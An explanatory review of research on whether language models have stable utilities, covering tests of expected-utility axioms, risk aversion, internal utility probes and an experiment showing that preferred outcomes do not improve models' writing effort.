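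When a model supplies its own probabilities, a surprising choice could come from either its beliefs or its utilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to separate the two. They ask the model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then look for the utilities that best explain the decisions given those probabilities.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied them. Models from several families consistently scored higher when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Models that answered immediately often failed even basic requirements, so Tak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, to study preferences in more detail.

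Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 choices such as $5 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average, so an agent that maximises expected money takes it. Across many amounts and probabilities, Qwen3 switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payment exceeded the certain sum. When the researchers fitted a utility function of the form x^ρ to its choices, ρ was close to 1, and the model weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities.

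Maximising expected money is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which utility is proportional to money. So Qwen3 fits the definition well over this range of choices. But a model that used the same rule to choose for Bernoulli's pauper would refuse to sell his lottery ticket for 9,000 ducats.

Qwen3 also strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown one. This looks like the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, but the preference alone doesn't violate expected utility theory, because the model might be treating the unknown chance as less than 50 per cent. Ellsberg's example needs a second pair of bets to rule out that explanation.

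The model's attitude to risk also changed easily. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the average payment. Adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity produced milder changes. Both methods only modestly reduced how often the model satisfied the axioms. A model can therefore choose fairly consistently under each prompt even though no single utility function describes its choices under all of them.

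Buchanan and Foster's results suggest the same conclusion. In one of their examples, option A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. For option B, the figures are 12 and 20 per cent. Suppose a model values an asset at its expected return minus k times its variance. Then A is worth 0.05 − 0.01k and B is worth 0.12 − 0.04k, so the model chooses A if k is above about 2.33. Buchanan and Foster used a quadratic formula with a single number for risk aversion and found that all twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees.

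Buchanan and Foster's models included some from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3. Their result may differ from Tak and colleagues' because of the method, since one study required an immediate one-token answer about investments and the other allowed written reasoning about sums of money. Risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, but Buchanan and Foster's test doesn't establish that the models do so. A rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance can violate independence, as in the earlier example of an agent that wanted a high average total with little variance.

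### What the model computes

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes a description of that outcome. For larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

A large model's internal activity contains information about how it ranks outcomes, but the model may not use that information to choose. To find out, researchers would have to alter the relevant activity and check whether the model's choices changed as the utilities predict.

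Buchanan and Foster took a more direct route. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token i a score uᵢ, and the probability of choosing that token is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (the sum of e^(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j),

where τ, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If only "A" and "B" have any real chance and A's score is higher by 1, the model answers "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster show that this is mathematically the same as an agent that adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total.

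But like Shah's construction, the formula holds for every language model and every prompt, including a model that always says "A". Calling the scores utilities is therefore no evidence that the model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster recognise this, so they also tested for transitivity and position effects.

They also trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. This is useful for anyone who wants to delegate financial decisions, but it doesn't show that other models choose by calculating utilities. Written reasoning comes closer to such a calculation, because a reasoning model can work out expected payments before it chooses. Tak and colleagues found that enabling reasoning moved models towards maximising expected payments.

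### Whether the preferences guide other behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models choose the option with the highest fitted utility when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the models were only answering questions about what they would choose.

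Zhou and Ackerman instead offered the outcomes as rewards for good work. Each model wrote essays, grant proposal summaries, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, that outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third.

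Three other language models, which could not see the promised outcomes, judged which entry was better in each of 8,400 pairs. They saw each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote, and Zhou and Ackerman left out ties. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
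|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt offering money for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Urges the model to do excellent work | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The main result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, whereas direct urging helped in 25. Urging also made the essays about 17 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added only 0.3 words. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing helped.

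Would an expected utility maximiser behave differently? Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning by d and costs it c in utility. It should make the effort if

d × (u(outcome) − u(no outcome)) > c.

If effort doesn't lower the agent's utility, the agent should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing. Many of the low-ranked outcomes involve saving lives, so it might write equally well for low- and high-ranked outcomes. But then it should also have done its best for the children's hospital, and urging should not have made so much difference, unless the urging gave it new information about what the judges wanted. If effort does lower the agent's utility, more valuable outcomes should sometimes have produced better work, but Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend.

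The models might also have treated d as zero because they didn't believe the competition was real or that their entry could affect the outcome. They wrote worse entries when winning would help a harmful cause, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, developers train models not to assist with harm, so the worse entries could be a learned reaction to the subject rather than a calculation about consequences.

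Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. A plausible reason is that the model ranks outcomes when someone asks it to compare them, but the writing task only requires a good essay, whichever outcome is on offer. This would also explain why direct instructions had such a large effect.

Preferences seem to matter more when the task involves choosing between the things the model has ranked. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models' preferences between entities affected their behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

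Critics can attribute such null results to the measurements. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that earlier work compared specific behaviour with broad personality traits, which predict it poorly even in people. Stated intentions to do a specific thing predict human behaviour much better. Zhou and Ackerman's comparison is open to a similar complaint, because a ranking of causes is only distantly related to the quality of a translation. But they were testing whether the ranking has such distant effects, and a preference that affects only answers to very similar questions is less of a safety concern.

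*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, then uses those preferences to predict the models' choices in games that involve the same four concerns. It compares only the last round of each game, so a model's failure to plan ahead can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from the models' choices, most consistently for the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the differences depended on the game and the model.

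Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available, and they accept that preferences could guide behaviour in other settings. Their experiments also don't test the reply to Shah about training, which concerns systems that developers reward for achieving results over many steps, because a writing competition requires little planning.
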